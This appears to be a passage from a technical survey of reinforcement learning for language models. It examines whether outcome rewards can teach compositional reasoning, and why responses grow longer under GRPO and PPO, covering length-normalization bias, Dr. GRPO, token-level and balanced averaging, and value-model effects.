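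Wang and colleagues assume that a reward for the final answer can teach a language model which steps to take and in what order. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, prove that it can under certain conditions. In their mathematical model, every response has the same number of steps, $S$. At each step, the language model chooses one of several operations it can already perform, and a checker examines only the final result. Training then reinforces the choices in correct responses.

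The outcome depends on what Barzilai and colleagues call the task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{the model chooses this operation at this step})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{it chooses a different one})}$$

Suppose a model gets 60% of answers right when it begins by factoring an equation and 30% when it begins another way. The ratio of these success rates, $\rho$, is 2. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the expected update has the same sign as $1 - 1/\rho$, which is +0.5 here, so factoring becomes more likely. With the percentages reversed, $\rho$ is 0.5 and the expression is −1, so factoring becomes less likely. This applies to a single step the same comparison that earlier explained how training can favor long responses over short ones.

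Now suppose that the right operation has a ratio of at least $1 + \mu$ at every step, for some positive margin $\mu$, that every wrong operation has a ratio below 1, and that both conditions continue to hold as the model improves. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with suitable training settings, the model will then very probably learn the correct sequence within

$$T = C\left(1+\frac{1}{\mu}\right)\frac{S^2\log(S/m)}{m^2}$$

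updates. $C$ is a constant, and $m$ is either the error rate one is willing to accept or the lowest starting probability of choosing the right operation at any step, whichever is smaller. Doubling the number of steps requires a little more than four times as many updates. Testing every possible sequence would take exponentially more attempts as $S$ grew. A model can therefore learn a long composition efficiently even though nobody grades its intermediate steps.

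The conditions hold if each mistake independently lowers the chance of a correct answer. If any single mistake halves that chance, $\mu$ is 1 however long the solution is. The conditions barely hold when being partly right brings no benefit. One example is a row of 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, where the answer is the product of a hidden selection of them. A model that includes even one wrong number or leaves out a right one does no better than guessing. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the margin is 1 in 524,288, and learning can take exponentially long. Barzilai and colleagues expect mistakes to do less damage in ordinary reasoning problems.

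Training can also settle on the wrong method if the starting model is weak. In their example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The checker accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, but "2, 2" only after a 1. Writing two 1s therefore always succeeds, while writing two 2s succeeds half the time. Let $p$ be the probability that the model writes a 1 at each step. If it writes a 1 at one step, its chance of success is $p$, because the other digit must also be a 1. If it writes a 2, its chance is $(1-p)/2$. Writing a 1 gives the better chance only if $p$ is above 1/3. A model that starts at 0.25 has a 25% chance of success after writing a 1 and 37.5% after writing a 2, so training pushes it toward 2s until it is stuck at a 50% success rate. A model that starts at 0.4 learns to write only 1s and always succeeds.

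Because every response in this theory has the same length, the theorem can't explain why responses grow. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which length can vary. The model sees the links of two separate chains and must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. It can follow the chain directly or wander back and forth until it happens to reach the end. Wandering earns almost the same reward, however long the response gets. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training still teaches a simple one-layer model to take the direct route if enough training problems start near the end of a chain. Without such easy problems, the model learns almost nothing.

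Experiments with more complex tasks also suggest that the results of reinforcement learning depend on what the model has already learned. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on arithmetic skills, then used reinforcement learning on problems that chained three to five of them. The models improved substantially if the fine-tuning had included chains of two skills, but not at all if it had covered the skills only separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning could teach models to combine skills they already had. The training problems matter too. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practicing skills one at a time did little for problems that combined them, while practicing on combined problems clearly helped.

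*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) measured composition without relying on response length or key phrases. It used Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. An answer such as A/(B − C/D) contains smaller expressions, so its structure shows one way to split the problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on puzzles of three and four numbers, leaving out the pattern A/B + C and every larger pattern that extends it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned to use the left-out patterns. The base model could already write them but very rarely did so where they were correct, so training seems to have taught it when they apply.

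Some structures remained harder than others. The same model was right 88% of the time when it divided one two-number expression by another, but 61% of the time when it divided a single number by an expression containing the other three. The gap was smaller in the 7-billion-parameter model, at 91% against 80%. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to looking ahead, because a model writing A/(B − C/D) must commit to the division before it writes the complicated part that follows. Reinforcement learning taught these models to recombine parts of solutions, but they remained less reliable when they had to plan ahead.

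## The case that averaging the loss over each response inflates length

DeepSeek, like Wang and colleagues, attributes longer responses to what the added text contributes to the answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu and colleagues identify a different possible cause in how the training loss is calculated. GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the response. This penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one, so the model may drift toward long wrong answers even if the extra text is useless.

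They write only that the growth in length "may also be attributed" to this bias, and in their own experiments responses still grew after they removed it.

### The weight of a single token

Liu and colleagues quote the objective that GRPO maximizes, leaving out the penalty for drift from a reference model:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\right], \qquad m_{i,t}=\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

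As before, $G$ is the group size and $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, which has $|o_i|$ tokens. The sums run over the responses in the group and the tokens in each response, and $m_{i,t}$ is what token $t$ contributes. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to token $t$, divided by the token's probability when the model generated the response. The clip function limits how much an update can increase the objective by moving this ratio far from 1.

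Right after the model has written its responses, nothing has changed yet, so every ratio is 1 and the clipping has no effect. The slope of the ratio then equals the slope of the token's log-probability, and the gradient simplifies to:

$$\nabla\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $q$ is the question. Each token has the weight $A_i/|o_i|$, apart from the factor $1/G$, which is the same for every response.

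Suppose the model writes correct responses of 200 and 400 tokens and wrong ones of 400 and 1,600. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing each advantage by the response's length gives per-token weights of +0.005, +0.0025, −0.0025 and −0.000625. These weights also apply to the token that ends each response, so the update discourages ending a wrong response at 400 tokens four times as strongly as ending one at 1,600. It encourages ending a correct response at 200 tokens twice as strongly as ending one at 400. Liu and colleagues conclude that GRPO favors short correct answers and long wrong ones.

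Averaging the loss over each response gives the 400-token and 1,600-token wrong answers the same total penalty, because 400 × 0.0025 and 1,600 × 0.000625 both equal 1. Liu and colleagues show that the totals should differ. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the gradient of the expected reward contains that sum without dividing it by length. Without the division, the 1,600-token answer would receive four times the total penalty of the 400-token one.

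### The same group under Dr. GRPO and token-level averaging

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by response length. Liu and colleagues suggest dividing by a constant instead, such as the token cap, which keeps the loss values manageable and treats all responses the same regardless of length.

DAPO, another training recipe, averages over all tokens in the group, as Chen and colleagues did for AceReason-Nemotron. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques for language models, explains the change by noting that when each response counts equally, a token in a long response has little influence, which makes it harder for the model to learn from long and complex solutions.

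The table gives the weight per token in the group above, assuming a constant of 2,000 for Dr. GRPO and leaving out the factor $1/G$ throughout.

| Response | Tokens | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Token-level averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | +0.005 | +0.00025 | +0.00154 |
| Correct | 400 | +0.0025 | +0.00025 | +0.00154 |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.0025 | −0.00025 | −0.00154 |
| Wrong | 1,600 | −0.000625 | −0.00025 | −0.00154 |

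For Dr. GRPO, the rewards minus their mean are ±0.5, and dividing 0.5 by 2,000 gives 0.00025. For token-level averaging, the advantages are ±1 and the group has 2,600 tokens, so each weight is 1/2,600, multiplied by 4 to match the other columns. The pattern within a column matters more than the size of its numbers, since trainers can compensate for size by changing the learning rate.

Within this group, the two alternatives differ only in scale, but they can differ more across groups. If a group had ten times as many tokens, token-level averaging would give each token a tenth of the weight, while Dr. GRPO would leave the weight per token unchanged.

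*Cliff* (2026) concludes that GRPO lengthens responses when, and only when, the correct ones are longer than the wrong ones, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues. It measures the pressure on length by, in effect, adding up the advantages of all tokens in the group. Here that gives 600 − 2,000 = −1,400, so training should shorten responses. But this calculation gives every token its full advantage, as token-level averaging does. If each token's advantage is first divided by the length of its response, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, as it is for every group.

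On this measure, dividing by length in the example removes a pressure to shorten responses but doesn't itself lengthen them, so other influences can lengthen them more easily. This effect is weaker than the one Liu and colleagues describe. Fatemi and colleagues, who explain the growth differently, object to Liu and colleagues' derivation altogether.

### When the bias would lengthen responses

Dividing by response length favors short correct answers as well as long wrong ones, so its overall effect should depend on how hard the training problems are. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that when most answers to a hard set of questions are wrong, the bias lengthens responses until the model can solve the majority. This would fit the usual course of training, in which a weak model gets many answers wrong at first.

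However, GRPO's advantages add up to zero in every group, so wrong answers don't gain total weight by being more numerous. A different team, also Liu and colleagues, expect low accuracy to favor longer responses in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, but they consider the effect on GRPO minor because correct and wrong responses roughly balance. They find it more pronounced in GSPO, a variant that works with the probabilities of whole responses.

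*RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently derived the same bias and compared two versions of a supervised training method. The version trained on both correct and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one trained only on correct answers. This suggests that learning from wrong answers contributes to length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging the loss over each response, because only one version learned from wrong answers at all.

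In some tasks, the same division should shorten the output. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) trained a model to find objects in crowded images. A response that lists about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Under standard GRPO, each token of the short response then has about ten times the weight. Early in training, short responses were also more likely to have a positive advantage, so the division pushed the model to report fewer objects. Whether the division inflates length therefore depends on which responses are long and which ones earn the reward.

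### The standard deviation and question difficulty

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards because, according to Liu and colleagues, dividing gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of responses is correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is largest when half the responses are correct and shrinks toward zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages most on very easy and very hard questions.

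*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the total positive weight on a question, averaged over its responses, as $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO, where $p$ is the question's success rate. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, it is $p(1-p)$. In both cases, the total negative weight is equally large.

| Share of correct responses | GRPO | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
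| 20% or 80% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Under GRPO, a question that the model solves 10% of the time has 60% of the weight of a question it solves half the time. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it has 36%. Questions solved half the time therefore count most under both rules, though GRPO narrows the gap. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the standard deviation as the size of the training signal. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO throws away the groups where it is zero.

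The distortion can be much larger when rewards can take values other than 0 and 1. If two responses score 0.500 and two score 0.502, dividing by the standard deviation of 0.001 gives them advantages of −1 and +1, as if two had failed and two had succeeded. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) uses Dr. GRPO because the division can give too much weight to uninformative groups.

This has no obvious effect on length. Questions solved 10% and 90% of the time get the same extra weight, and the division scales every token in a group by the same factor.

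### The same division in PPO software

Liu and colleagues found that four PPO projects besides Open-Reasoner-Zero (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and SimpleRL-Zero) also have code that divides the loss by response length, although the formula does not. Such code was in use before GRPO was published.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the habit came from pretraining, where developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so taking the mean over a block always divides by the same number. In reinforcement learning, responses vary in length, so the same code divides by a different number for each one. Whatever its origin, the mismatch they found extends the doubt about Open-Reasoner-Zero's growth to other PPO runs that used this software.

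### Training with Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model with both Dr. GRPO and ordinary GRPO, using questions from the MATH training set. Response length still rose with the reward in the Dr. GRPO run. The researchers tested both versions on five mathematics benchmarks during training.

At first, the GRPO run followed the same course. Later, when the reward improved more slowly, responses kept growing under GRPO but stopped under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the benchmarks substantially shorter, and accuracy did not fall.

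The later part of the run is the best evidence for the bias. If longer responses were improving accuracy, length should level off when accuracy does, as it did under Dr. GRPO. The shorter wrong answers under Dr. GRPO also fit, because dividing the loss by length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. The bias can't explain the early growth under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length.

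Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The length division is the more likely cause, because the other scales long and short responses in a group equally. The experiment also used a single small model, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect would be in a model the size of R1-Zero.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-3.2-3B, a model that is weak at mathematics, after continuing its pretraining on mathematical text. As in other models, accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, which could be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. Liu and colleagues again hedge, saying that the increase "might be due to the optimization bias".

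Their benchmark scores show how much a Llama model could still improve with Dr. GRPO. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| With further pretraining on mathematical text | 6.0 | 14.8 |
| With questions and answers added to that pretraining | 0.1 | 20.7 |

The last model's accuracy started near zero partly because it rarely produced a usable answer in the tests, so its gain overstates the improvement in reasoning. The middle row is better evidence of improvement, with accuracy more than doubling under the method that restrained length.

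Dr. GRPO raised the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3%. Liu and colleagues limited responses to 3,000 tokens because the base model could only handle about 4,000 tokens of text. A large gain was therefore possible without responses of tens of thousands of tokens. The benchmark comparison had no matching GRPO run, so the score doesn't show that Dr. GRPO is more accurate than GRPO.

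Other researchers have adopted the correction. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which studied training on only correct or only wrong responses, repeated its comparison with the Dr. GRPO variant and found the same trends in accuracy. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses Dr. GRPO throughout, citing the uneven updates that dividing by length produces.

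### Whether the bias affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Liu and colleagues introduce the bias as a possible explanation for R1-Zero's lengthening responses, but the objective they quote is not the one that DeepSeek printed for that model. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this instead, again without the penalty for drift:

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(r_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(r_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right], \qquad r_i = \frac{\pi(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

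In this formula, $r_i$ is a probability ratio for the whole response, not a reward, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the response. The formula does not divide by the response length, $|o_i|$. DeepSeek repeats the equation in its supplement, where it compares GRPO with PPO, and divides the advantage by the standard deviation in both places. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) also notes that this objective works on whole responses, unlike the original GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*.

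Taken literally, the equation has no length bias. The ratio for a response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so at the start of an update its gradient is the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities. Each token therefore gets the full weight $A_i$, whatever the response's length. If R1-Zero was trained this way, its training was like Dr. GRPO, except that it also divided the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards.

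But DeepSeek may have printed a simplified formula. A ratio that is a product over thousands of tokens is hard to control. If an update raised the probability of each of 5,000 tokens by 0.1%, the ratio for the response would be $1.001^{5000}$, or about 148. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* measured such ratios during GRPO training and found that they became very unstable as responses grew. This is a reason to doubt that DeepSeek used them without adjustment.

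One clue in favor of the literal reading is that DeepSeek set the clipping limit $\varepsilon$ to 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the later model. The standard DAPO limits are 0.2 and 0.28. A limit of 10 would hardly ever affect the ratio of a single token, but it could be a sensible choice for a whole response. DeepSeek says a lower limit would cut off the gradient for many tokens. That could happen under either reading, since clipping a whole response also removes the gradient for every token in it.

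The supplement's comparison with PPO discusses how PPO's penalty for drift affects length, but not how DeepSeek's code averaged the loss. The five PPO projects show that code can divide by length even when the formula does not. The published equations therefore don't support attributing R1-Zero's growth to this bias, but they can't rule it out either.

R1-Zero's responses also fit the bias poorly. Correct and wrong responses both grew about eightfold, but dividing the loss by length should have favored longer wrong responses and shorter correct ones. This mismatch doesn't rule out the bias, because a model writes each response without advance information about whether it will be wrong, so a habit of writing long wrong responses could spread to correct ones.

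### Whether an averaging rule can be neutral

Weighting all tokens equally would avoid any distortion from dividing by response length, but *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that it gives more total weight to whichever side, correct or wrong, has longer responses. In the group of four above, the correct responses average 300 tokens and the wrong ones 1,000. Token-level averaging therefore gives the wrong side 3.3 times the weight of the correct side, while GRPO weights the two sides equally.

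Their alternative averages over tokens separately among the correct and the wrong responses, then weights each average by the number of responses on that side:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{BA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k}{G}\,\mathcal{L}_{+} + \frac{G-k}{G}\,\mathcal{L}_{-}\right]$$

Here $k$ is the number of responses with a positive advantage, and $\mathcal{L}_{+}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{-}$ are the average contributions of tokens in responses with positive and negative advantages. On the scale of the earlier table, every token in a correct response gets +0.0033 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.001. The long wrong answer now gets the same penalty per token as the short one, and the correct responses together have the same total weight as the wrong ones.

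Huang and colleagues compared the three rules on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, and two sets of training problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. They trained for 500 steps and kept everything else the same. The table shows the average accuracy on six benchmarks at the last step, in percent.

| Model and training set | Per response (GRPO) | Token-level (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
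| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

The balanced rule had the highest accuracy at the end of training in three of the four settings, though usually by a small margin. It had the highest peak accuracy in only two. Token-level averaging, now the default in software such as verl, tended to lose more accuracy late in training, especially on Qwen3-1.7B.

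Huang and colleagues explain the differences by response length. Token-level averaging should do better when lengths vary widely but correct and wrong responses have similar average lengths, while averaging per response should do better when lengths vary little but wrong responses are clearly longer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was closer to the first case and Qwen3-1.7B to the second, and their peak scores mostly fit this explanation. The explanation is plausible, but two models aren't enough to establish it. The comparison also covers accuracy and stability, so it doesn't show how much each averaging method lengthens responses.

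Huang and colleagues call the extra weight on long wrong answers a bias. Liu and colleagues' derivation implies that the extra weight is correct, because the gradient of the expected reward sums over all the tokens. If long answers to a question are more often wrong, the model earns more reward by avoiding them. Liu and colleagues want an averaging rule whose updates follow the expected reward, while Huang and colleagues want one that keeps length from affecting how much right and wrong answers each count.

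According to a theorem from July 2026, no weighting by length can be both unbiased and length-invariant when the reward depends only on the outcome. In the group of four, for example, Dr. GRPO keeps the sum that the gradient requires, which gives the 1,600-token answer four times the total weight of the 400-token answer. GRPO gives both answers the same total weight, but only by reducing the weight of each token in the longer one.

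Ding and colleagues' theorem depends on explicit assumptions about which behaviors a model can represent, as Schwab (2026) points out in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*. An earlier paper from Ding's group, *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests avoiding the choice by training on pairs of responses of equal length. It argues that the deeper problem is comparing responses of unequal length at all.

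Schwab works out when a biased update still improves the model, for training that uses one response per question and compares its reward with the average across questions rather than within a GRPO group. If all correct responses have one length and all wrong ones another, a small enough update still raises the success rate despite dividing by length. Dividing by length can do harm only if lengths vary among the correct responses or among the wrong ones.

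In Schwab's counterexample, a model fails after 100 steps with probability 10%, succeeds after one step with probability 10%, and succeeds after 100 steps with probability 80%. Dividing the loss by length gives the single step of the short success 100 times the weight of a step in the long one. The update makes the short success more likely, but mostly by taking probability from the long success, and the chance of failure rises. With these probabilities, failure becomes more likely only if the other outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short success.

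Division by length can hurt training early on without making the final result worse. In a separate simulation, Schwab found that training with it lost reward at first, then recovered and overtook training without it.

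## Growth that remains after the averaging is corrected

Dividing the loss by response length can't explain why responses from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus grew longer, because its training gave every token the same weight. *Sample More to Think Less* (Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that they grew from 4,000 tokens to 14,000 in 100 steps of GRPO, which used only 6,400 mathematics problems. Before those steps, the 14-billion-parameter model had already learned to write long chains of thought from solutions generated by OpenAI's o3-mini.

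Responses to test questions grew too. On AIME 2025, average length rose from 10,900 tokens to 14,800, and accuracy rose from 64.2% to 72.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, length rose by about as much, from 6,600 tokens to 10,700, but accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 67.5%.

Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that equal weighting also gives long correct responses more total weight, which reinforces the wordy style the model learned from its examples. But long wrong responses gain weight too. In 72% of the AIME 2025 questions for which the trained model gave both correct and wrong responses, the longer responses were more likely to be wrong. If the training problems were similar, equal weighting should have made responses shorter.

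### The reward for Phi-4-reasoning-plus

Part of the growth may have come from the reward. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft adjusted the accuracy score for length, partly to make the model think more when its answers were wrong. The table is calculated from the published formula and leaves out a small separate penalty for repeated phrases.

| Response length in tokens | Score if correct | Score if wrong |
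|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | −0.92 |
| 1,851 | 1.00 | −0.75 |
| 3,702 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 25,600 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 31,744 (the cap) | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, but with this reward it can learn to favor the longer ones. If two wrong responses have 1,851 tokens and two have 5,000, their scores are −0.75, −0.75, −0.5 and −0.5, which GRPO turns into advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The long wrong responses get the same advantage as correct responses would in a group that was half right and half wrong. A response that reached the cap without ending also scored −0.5, so it did no worse than the best wrong answer.

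However, wrong answers get no extra reward for length beyond 3,702 tokens, and the average response was already about that long when training began. The reward could have made the shortest responses longer, but it gave no direct incentive for responses to grow from 4,000 tokens to 14,000.

### Wrong answers and the end token

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth to wrong answers themselves. It rejects the derivation behind Dr. GRPO because a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the number that divides it. This is correct for the response as a whole, since a 400-token and a 1,600-token wrong answer get the same total penalty. But the argument for Dr. GRPO is about the weight of each token, including the one that ends the response, and that weight does shrink as the response gets longer. The paper uses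 the same fact in another theorem, where a short correct response gets a stronger push than a long one because GRPO divides its loss by a smaller number.

Their own account of GRPO starts with the end token. In a response of $T$ tokens with advantage $A$, this token contributes $-A\rho/T$ to the loss, where $\rho$ is its new probability divided by its old one. If $A$ is −1 and $T$ is 400, lowering the token's probability by 10% reduces the loss by 0.1/400, or 0.00025. If $A$ is +1, raising the probability by 10% reduces the loss by the same amount. Training therefore makes the model less likely to stop where a wrong response stopped and more likely to stop where a correct one did.

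The proof changes only the end token and holds the rest of the response fixed, but real training changes every token. A wrong response of 400 tokens contains 399 earlier points where the model could have stopped but continued. The update makes each of those continuations less likely too, which leaves more probability for the alternatives, including stopping.

A simple model shows which effect is stronger. Suppose that the chance of stopping is the same small number $s$ at every token, so that responses average $1/s$ tokens. The log-probability of a response of length $T$ changes with $s$ at the rate

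$$\frac{d}{ds}\Big[(T-1)\log(1-s)+\log s\Big]=\frac{1-sT}{s(1-s)}$$

The quantity $1-sT$ is positive for responses shorter than average and negative for longer ones. A penalty reverses the sign, so penalizing a short wrong response lengthens future responses and penalizing a long one shortens them. If the average is 1,000 tokens, $1-sT$ is +0.6 for a wrong response of 400 tokens and −0.6 for one of 1,600, and the two effects cancel. If GRPO divides each value by the response's length, they become 0.0015 and −0.000375, and responses get longer on balance. In this model, wrong answers lengthen responses overall only because of this division, which Fatemi and colleagues say others have misunderstood.

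Responses became shorter during training in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, which trained models to write code. Many failed responses were too long, and some early ones repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens without giving an answer. The paper suggests that length fell because shorter responses were more likely to finish within the token limit.

### The loss under PPO

Fatemi and colleagues have a separate argument for PPO, in which advantages vary from token to token. Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which token $t$ changes the value model's prediction of the final reward. The token's advantage is

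$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the outcome affects earlier tokens. At the last token, $\delta$ is the actual reward minus the last prediction, which Fatemi and colleagues call $R$. They prove that for long responses and $\lambda$ below 1, the average loss is proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

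plus an error term. The last token gets the full $R$, the one before it gets $\lambda R$, the one before that $\lambda^2R$, and so on. These shares add up to $R/(1-\lambda)$, which PPO then averages over $T$ tokens. With $R=-0.5$ and $\lambda=0.95$, a wrong response of 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.01, and one of 10,000 tokens has a loss of 0.001. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer responses when answers are wrong and shorter ones when they are right.

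The error term could be larger than the effect. It can reach $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the prediction from one token to the next before the last token, and it doesn't shrink as responses grow. The error is guaranteed to stay below 0.001 only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.00005. Errors in opposite directions will partly cancel, so the real error may be much smaller than this limit.

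The conclusion also doesn't follow from the theorem. A lower loss for long responses doesn't mean that training moves the model toward them, because updates depend on the gradient of the loss, not its value. In GRPO, the advantages in each group add up to zero, so apart from the penalty for drift, the loss is zero at the start of every update, whether responses are long or short. The model still learns.

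PPO can still push toward longer responses, because it penalizes the end of a wrong response much more than the earlier tokens. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, the end token gets all of $R$, while a token 100 places earlier gets about 0.6% of it. The update therefore discourages stopping there but barely discourages the earlier tokens that continued the response. In the simple model above, this lengthens responses even without division by length. Correct answers have the opposite effect, so the result depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers and on how far each one's reward is from the prediction.

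### Training on unsolvable problems

Fatemi and colleagues tested their explanation on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. They chose four olympiad problems that the model never solved in many attempts, so every response earned a reward of −0.5. They trained it on these problems using PPO with a 20,000-token limit. Responses grew longer as the loss fell.

This is good evidence that length can grow without making answers more accurate, since no answer was ever correct. Fatemi and colleagues overstate how strongly the close match between loss and length supports their claim that minimizing the loss drives the growth. They call the match direct evidence, but with the reward fixed at −0.5, their formula implies that the loss falls whenever length rises, whatever the cause.

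The effect also requires a value model that keeps making errors. If it learned to predict −0.5 from every point, $R$ would be zero and wrong answers would no longer affect response length. Fatemi and colleagues explain that the model's predictions start near zero and that a penalty for changing them too quickly keeps them too high.

GRPO gave the opposite result. When Fatemi and colleagues used it on four olympiad problems that the same model couldn't solve, every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for drift from the reference model remained. Responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, so the PPO experiment can't directly explain that model's growth.

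Training sets usually also contain problems that the model can sometimes solve. Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, initially solving 37.5%, 25% and 16% of attempts, respectively. In every set, under both PPO and GRPO, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. This happened even in the hardest set, where wrong answers initially outnumbered correct ones by about five to one. However, the model already wrote very long responses, so it had more to cut than a base model would.

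The choice of training problems can determine whether responses grow or shrink. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, with the same algorithm on different data. Response length fell sharply when they used a broad set of science and chart questions, and grew when they added competition mathematics. They attribute the difference to the more complex reasoning that the mathematics problems require.

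Fatemi and colleagues accept that longer responses can improve accuracy. They propose that wrong answers first make responses longer, some of the extra text happens to lead to a correct answer, and training then reinforces that text. This reverses DeepSeek's order of cause and effect, but only at the start. Once longer responses succeed more often, training rewards them for the reason DeepSeek gives.

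### The settings that restrain length in PPO

Fatemi and colleagues warn against setting $\lambda$ to 1. The outcome then affects every token equally, and the possible error in the average loss grows in proportion to the response's length. In their run with $\lambda=1$ on four olympiad problems, the targets for the value model began to grow exponentially around step 100, although the reward never changed. On four solvable problems, responses did get shorter, but this took many more steps than the roughly 40 needed in a similar run with a lower $\lambda$.

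DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active for each token. PPO was considerably less accurate than GRPO with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source software, but nearly as accurate with $\lambda$ at 1.

Fatemi and colleagues wanted stable training and short responses on a handful of problems, while DeepSeek wanted accuracy. A low $\lambda$ keeps a distant outcome from adding noise, but the reward then hardly reaches the early steps of a long solution, except through the value model's predictions. With many training problems, the noise may average out, which would make $\lambda=1$ the better choice. Open-Reasoner-Zero used $\lambda=1$ and its responses still grew, so the uneven penalty that comes with a lower $\lambda$ can't explain the best-known growth under PPO.

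DeepSeek notes that PPO's penalty for drift from the reference model may also restrain length, because it adds up over a response. If the penalty averages 0.00005 per token, it subtracts 0.05 from the reward for a 1,000-token response and 0.5 from the reward for a 10,000-token response, which is half the usual reward for a correct answer. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. DeepSeek also periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained, which let R1-Zero move further from its starting point.

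Without this restraint, responses can grow much longer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on legal and financial questions with no effective penalty for drift. Average length rose from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, just under the 5,000-token cap, which by the end cut off between 35% and 96% of responses. Length also rose with every grading model tested on these questions. But those graders may have scored longer answers higher, and there was no comparison run with an effective penalty.

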